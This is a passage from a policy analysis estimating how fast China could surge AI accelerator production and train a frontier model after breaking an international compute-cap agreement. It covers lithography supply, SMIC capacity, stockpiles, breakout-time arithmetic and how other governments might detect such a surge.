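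But many of these scanners make memory, which a surge would also need, and others make chips for cars and industry. Moving a scanner and getting it to work accurately again normally takes months and the manufacturer's help. A new line would also need etching, deposition and inspection machines.

### Proposed limits on sales and service

The main new restriction proposed in 2026 is the MATCH Act, a US bill introduced in April. The original version covered all immersion scanners. According to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*, a House committee approved a narrower text that would have US agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment, such as DUV light sources, and then press allies to match American controls on sales and service. By mid-October neither chamber had passed the bill.

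EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reports that the bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November. IO+ reports that the Dutch were concerned about sovereignty and ASML's business. Those concerns would probably count for less if China had just broken an international agreement.

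ASML's sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales of immersion scanners might slow China but would not stop it from developing its own. ASML has a commercial interest in that argument, but a cut-off would give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to accept inferior domestic machines.

### Chinese scanners

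SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker, showed a new platform in November 2026. *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026) describes it as a dry rather than immersion system that uses 365 nm or 248 nm light. With 248 nm light and the best dry lenses, a single exposure can print lines at a pitch of about 150 nm. That is slightly too coarse even for the upper wiring that Ahmad and Wagner measured in SMIC's N+3 process. SMEE's machines could handle some undemanding layers of an Ascend die, but not the fine ones.

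SMEE claims that over 90 percent of the platform's key components are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Global Times, a state newspaper, quotes the company as saying its machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers and operate over 92 percent of the time. No outside test has confirmed these figures. A small fleet could account for the wafer total. If SMEE counts a wafer each time it passes through a machine, eight machines exposing 150 wafers an hour could reach 10 million in a year.

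The more relevant product is an immersion scanner that state-owned Shanghai Aishengna has begun mass-producing, according to a July 2026 Reuters report (Potkin 2026). The report's single unnamed source said the machine needs further testing and is far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since 2025.

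The Information's sources expected five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* compares this with the 131 immersion scanners ASML shipped in 2025. *Конкурент ASML*, published on the Ukrainian site bin.ua, reports that some critical parts still come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers are limiting production.

Twenty-five domestic scanners could still help a surge. At half the speed assumed for ASML's, they could expose about 1.5 million layers a month, slightly more than 20,000 wafers need. But Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has published the domestic scanner's speed or alignment accuracy. If it can't align well enough for multipatterning, SMIC could use it only for coarser layers or for 28 nm chips, which would free ASML scanners for finer work.

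The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate when China could have scanners in large-scale commercial use. One method starts from the date China began and adds the time the whole industry needed. The other matches China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine and assumes China will progress from there at the rate ASML did.

| Goal | Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Industry history | 2002 + 30 years, or 2011 + 27 | 2032–2038 |
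| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Matching machines | 2025 + 8 to 11 years | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry history | 2015 or 2021, + 23 years | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Matching machines | 2025 + 12 to 14 years | 2037–2039 |

These dates are a rough starting point because they come from one company's experience. China can skip methods that failed for ASML, hire former ASML employees and take apart imported machines. But Chinese suppliers of lenses, lasers and resist have much less experience than ASML's had. The forecast's standard is also higher than a surge would require, because a state in a hurry could accept slow machines and low yields.

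China's EUV prototype is much further from production. TrendForce, citing Reuters, says the machine was completed in early 2025 and generates EUV light but has yet to produce a working chip. When Reuters revealed it in December 2025, the government's target for working chips was 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Mass production would still be years away after the first working chip. The prototype also contains parts from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers, so it doesn't show that China can build an EUV machine without imports.

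The project may help with repairs much sooner. About 100 recent graduates are reverse-engineering lithography components, according to a Reuters report cited by the AI Futures Project. Engineers who can take apart and reassemble foreign scanners could also help maintain the ones China already has.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

China is stronger in the other machines that multipatterning needs. Self-aligned patterning depends heavily on deposition and etching. Naura makes equipment for both, as well as for cleaning, and AMEC specialises in etching. The AI Futures Project says Chinese toolmakers' sales have risen sharply because export controls have led chipmakers to adopt their equipment. But sales don't show how many steps of a 7 nm process Chinese machines can handle.

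A proposal by Chinese academics and industry executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, suggests that large gaps remain in China's domestic chip production. Their goals for the years to 2030 were a stable 14 nm production chain and the trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm line, which implies that China did not yet have such a line. Inspection is a particular weakness because factories rely on it to find the causes of defects, and the American company KLA dominates the market for inspection equipment.

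### How far the hoarded equipment would go

Chinese chipmakers have bought large amounts of foreign equipment. heise's *Lithography systems* reports that five leading American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers earned about $38 billion in China in 2024, or 39 percent of their revenue. IO+ says that CXMT and YMTC have stored enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, but again gives no source.

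Huawei is equipping factories of its own. Patel and colleagues estimate that it has bought over $9 billion of tools to use and to copy. They also say that the $2.8 billion SiCarrier has raised is going into factories for Huawei. These plants could provide more cleanrooms and machines for a surge, and their engineers may be able to repair equipment that they have taken apart. However, the $9 billion of tools may not all be in working production lines, since some may lack matching equipment and others may be in pieces.

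Stockpiles would probably keep existing lines running for at least a year after a cut-off, provided they had enough photoresist. SMIC needs few scanners for its present advanced output, and China has many others that could supply parts. After the stockpiles ran down, falling yields could outweigh any gain from new lines, especially for large dies. Growth would be less certain from the start, because Chinese engineers would have to install and adjust machines without the manufacturers' help.

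Resist purchases could also give other governments some warning. Because resist spoils within about a year, a state preparing for a cut-off would have to stockpile it shortly beforehand, mostly from Japanese suppliers. A sudden rise in orders without a matching rise in wafer production would be a reason to investigate.

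## How long a surge would take and how much compute would matter

A rise in resist orders would help other governments only if they had time to act. That time would depend on how quickly the surging state could turn wafers into a working cluster and how large the cluster had to be.

### From wafer to cluster

Logic and memory wafers can go through their factories at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long this stage takes. SMIC and CXMT don't publish times for each step, so the times in the table are estimates. The logic estimate is based on the number of mask layers in SMIC's processes, and the rest are based on rough industry norms.

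| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3–6 | 60 to 75 mask layers at 1.5 to 2.5 days each |
| Memory wafers, stacking and testing | 4–6, alongside the logic | typical for HBM |
| Packaging and final test | 1–2 | typical for large packages |
| **Finished accelerators** | **5–8** | |
| Building cabinets, installing and debugging them | 2–4 | typical for large clusters |
| **Working cluster** | **7–12** | |

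Two outside estimates fit the row for finished accelerators. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip, and JP Morgan estimated eight months for SMIC's Ascends. Epoch AI's figure is a modelling assumption, and JP Morgan's is public only second-hand. In the first year, a state would get seven months of additional output with a five-month lag, but only four with an eight-month lag.

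Multipatterning adds steps, but wafers in any factory spend much of their time waiting for the next machine. A simple rule relates that time to the number of unfinished wafers:

wafers in progress = wafers started per month × months in the factory

If SMIC started 20,000 advanced wafers a month and each took six months, it would have 120,000 unfinished wafers at any time. Once SMIC has printed the first layers of a phone processor on a wafer, it can't turn that wafer into Ascend dies, so the line would keep delivering phone chips for months after a switch to accelerators. A government in a hurry could scrap the unfinished phone wafers to shorten the queues.

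A factory can also rush a small batch by sending it to the front of every queue. This could save months for a few dozen wafers, but not for all 20,000, because they would have to wait behind each other.

Installation can overlap with production. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built its first cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building in Memphis. Matching that compute would take about 200,000 Ascend 950s in some 3,100 cabinets, but workers could install the first cabinets while SMIC was still making dies for the rest. Only the last few months of installation would add to the total time, provided the site already had power and cooling.

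Other governments could detect a surge on its first day if they had inspectors inside SMIC, who could see a change of masks. If they relied on satellites, they might see nothing until construction crews or cooling equipment arrived at a data centre, which could be half a year later.

### Stored parts, running lines and new factories

A surge could draw on stored parts, factories already running, or new factories. The table compares how soon each could supply a working cluster and how much compute it could add.

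| Route | First working cluster | Output in H100-equivalents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging stored parts | 3–6 months | about 63,000 a month until the parts run out | size of the stock |
| Switching advanced lines to accelerators | 7–12 months | 63,000–200,000 a month | packaging plants and displaced customers |
| New factory, with building and machines ready | 13–24 months | depends on the machines | installation without foreign help |
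| New factory, with machines still to order | 3–4 years | depends on the machines | deliveries |

Stored parts are the fastest source because they need only packaging and installation. The rate of 63,000 H100-equivalents a month assumes that packaging plants produce 125,000 working Ascends a month, the pace Epoch AI expects in 2026, and that each Ascend provides half an H100-equivalent. Stored parts would add little at the end of 2026 because Huawei has used most of its foreign memory. A state that had hidden enough dies and memory for 240,000 accelerators could package them all in about two months.

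Switching the running lines would take longer but produce far more. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend 950 dies at a 35 percent yield, and Huawei gave the chips slower memory, China could make about 200,000 H100-equivalents a month. Packaging plants would then have to assemble 500,000 accelerators a month, about three times as many as they do now. If they couldn't expand, output would stay near 63,000 H100-equivalents a month. SMIC would also have to convert any lines that still run the older N+2 process, or use them to make the larger 910C dies.

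SMIC has almost no idle capacity, since its factories were nearly full in the third quarter of 2026. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports that monthly capacity grew during the quarter from 1.097 million to 1.117 million 200-millimetre-equivalent wafers. By area, the increase equals about 9,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced chips, but it covers every kind of chip SMIC makes. Producing more Ascend chips would therefore mean producing fewer chips for other customers.

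Displacing SMIC's foreign customers would not free much capacity. According to Global Times, Chinese buyers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue in that quarter and American buyers 7.8 percent. Most of the displaced orders would be Chinese, and at 7 nm many would be for Huawei's own phones.

SMIC moves capacity between products when demand changes. 世界新聞網's *中芯：AI算力供不應求 2027半導體產能非常緊缺* quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, as saying that the company gave the capacity freed by weak phone orders to specialty memory and power chips. Phone chips fell from 21.5 to 14.3 percent of SMIC's wafer revenue in a year, but total revenue grew, so phone revenue fell by only about a tenth. These shifts were probably on mature lines, so they show that SMIC can reschedule production quickly but not how many accelerators it could add. Zhao also said SMIC would run more engineering and research wafers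 in the fourth quarter. A government could postpone that work to free capacity, but yields would then improve more slowly.

New factories are too slow to help once a surge has begun. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Che and Baptista, 2026) reports that some of SMIC's equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive. Installing the machines and getting good wafers from them might take another six to twelve months, followed by the same 7 to 12 months as on an existing line. The delivery times are for a customer that suppliers are still willing to serve. After a breakout, foreign deliveries would stop, so a new factory would matter only if its machines were already in the country.

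A departing state would also have accelerators already in use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, implying a total of roughly 2 million. A state that expelled inspectors could use those chips within days, unless they contained locks that foreign governments controlled.

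Hidden chips would be just as quick to use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide. A factory surge matters most if most of a state's existing chips have already been found, locked or dismantled under an agreement.

### The arithmetic of a training run

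The time a training run takes depends on the compute it needs and how much of the hardware's speed the developers can use:

training time = operations / (H100-equivalents × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × utilisation)

An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so the conversion works for either.

Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents. At 30 percent utilisation, these chips would together perform 880,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or 2.6 × 10²⁰, useful operations a second. Outside estimates put the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would take the chips 1.9 million seconds, or 22 days. With a tenth as many chips, it would take about 220 days.

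The next table shows the same calculation for other runs and for the 12 percent utilisation that the Shenzhen institute had before it tuned its software.

| Training run | Operations | 880,000 H100e at 30% | 880,000 H100e at 12% | 88,000 H100e at 30% | 88,000 H100e at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed limit | 10²⁴ | 1 hour | 3 hours | 11 hours | 27 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 22 days | 55 days | 220 days | 550 days |
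| Highest proposed limit | 10²⁷ | 44 days | 110 days | 440 days | 3 years |
| Projected frontier run, early 2026 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 80 days | 200 days | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |

The columns for 880,000 are unrealistic in peacetime because one year's output would not all be in one cluster. Huawei makes the chips over twelve months and sells them to many customers, who use a lot of them to run finished models. DeepSeek's planned purchase of 160,000 950DTs, about 80,000 H100-equivalents, is a better guide to the size of a single large cluster. A government could order companies to pool their chips, but moving them would take months, and training across distant sites would lower utilisation.

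Half of the accelerators, the 750,000 950PRs, also have low-bandwidth memory. They provide 43 percent of the compute. The other 500,000 H100-equivalents alone would need 39 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's. The 950PRs could still help with pre-training, but much less with reinforcement learning.

The calculation covers one successful training run. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments, failed runs and smaller test models, often more than on the final run. A state could skip some of this by copying a published design, but not if it wanted to get ahead of everyone else.

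### From decision to trained model

The same formula shows how many chips a state would need to finish a run in a given time. Breakout time, from the decision to a trained model, is then:

breakout time = production lag + chips needed / monthly output + installation + training

The table assumes that the state switches its running lines, trains for three months at 30 percent utilisation and starts with no usable chips. The shorter times assume a five-month lag, 200,000 H100-equivalents a month and two months of installation after the last chips arrive. The longer times assume an eight-month lag, 63,000 H100-equivalents a month and four months of installation.

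| Training run | H100-equivalents needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 217,000 | 11–18 months |
| 10²⁷ operations | 433,000 | 12–22 months |
| Projected frontier run, early 2026 | 780,000 | 14–27 months |

Most of these times are shorter than the two to three years that the September 2026 forum post on AI breakout time proposed as a target. The shortest, for a run the size of Grok 4, is slightly under the one-year breakout time that negotiators sought for Iran. Storing enough parts for the whole cluster in advance would save four to six months. For a run the size of Grok 4, that would take about 1.1 million Ascend 950 dies, plus memory.

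Poor utilisation could add more delay than slow factories. At 12 percent utilisation, the projected frontier run would need nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, and breakout would take 20 to 46 months. The figures assume that yields hold up without foreign maintenance, which becomes less likely as a surge goes on.

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is so low that new factories hardly matter. A three-month run of that size needs about 430 H100-equivalents, fewer than any large Chinese technology company already has. SMIC could make the dies for that many from around 42 wafers.

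### What counts as enough

Huawei's output looks negligible or dangerous depending on the comparison. It is under 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 production. In theory, Nvidia's chips from that year could complete the Grok 4 training run in less than a day. The comparison with Nvidia suits questions about a commercial race, where the company with more compute can run more experiments and serve more customers.

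Even in a race, a country's share of new chips is a poor guide to how good its models are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese developers could stay that close partly because they also use imported and rented chips and can learn from published research. In a breakout, they would lose those chips but could still use the research.

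A surge can also be measured against the best models other countries trained before a compute cap. A state that wanted the best model in the world would have to match and then surpass them. If the cap began in early 2026, matching them would take about a year of Huawei's output by the projection above, and perhaps much less if American training runs were smaller than projected.

The third is a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to automate AI research or help make a biological weapon. Other countries' chips don't matter here, because a model that passed the threshold would be dangerous even if Americans had a better one. MIRI concedes that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so it chose a low limit. If the true threshold is near 10²⁷ operations, a three-month run would need about half of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. If it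 is near 10²⁵, about 4,300 H100-equivalents could reach it in three months.

### Better methods and a frozen frontier

Better training methods lower the second and third yardsticks every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as MIRI estimates, the requirement after t years is:

operations needed = operations needed today / 3ᵗ

Training a model as capable as Grok 4 would then take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations after three years instead of 5 × 10²⁶. A three-month run would need a cluster of about 8,000 H100-equivalents instead of 217,000, slightly below the size that satellites can reliably detect. After less than six years, developers could train such a model without exceeding MIRI's limit, unless members lowered it.

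A ban on research could slow this down, but people disagree about how much. If the rate were 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, reaching MIRI's limit would take about 15 years. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, relies on suppressing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. In a forum discussion of the scenario, one critic argued that researchers who could still share ideas would probably find a method efficient enough for modest hardware. Another commenter replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, in which case a cap would slow research as well as training. A third thought that heavy limits on compute could in many cases add 15 to 30 years of delay on their own.

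If most progress depends on scale, a state with a small cluster would have trouble discovering better methods itself, but it could still use methods that others had published.

A cap also makes a slow supply of chips more valuable because the compute needed to match the frontier stops growing. Suppose the state makes 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, either in an open race or after breaking a cap that everyone else keeps. The table compares its accumulated chips with the number needed to match the frontier in a three-month run at 30 percent utilisation, starting from the projected run of early 2026.

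| Years of production | Chips accumulated | Needed in a race | Needed under a cap, same methods | Needed under a cap, methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 million | 3.1 million | 0.78 million | 0.26 million |
| 2 | 1.8 million | 12 million | 0.78 million | 0.09 million |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 50 million | 0.78 million | 0.03 million |

In the race, frontier compute grows fourfold a year, so the state falls further behind even though its stock keeps growing. Under the cap, it has enough chips within a year, and the early ones would still be useful by then. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that developers have kept using older generations for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that began with the H100 in 2022.

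The cap column applies only while other countries keep to the agreement. Once they noticed the breach, they could resume training with far more chips than the state that broke it. If the agreement had only locked those chips or limited their use, they could probably resume within weeks, and the state's small share of world compute would matter again. If they had dismantled their clusters, they would also have to wait for their factories to make new chips. TSMC needs about three months to make a comparable accelerator, so if they detected the surge when it began and still had working factories, they could start catching up before a state using older processes had its first new cluster running.
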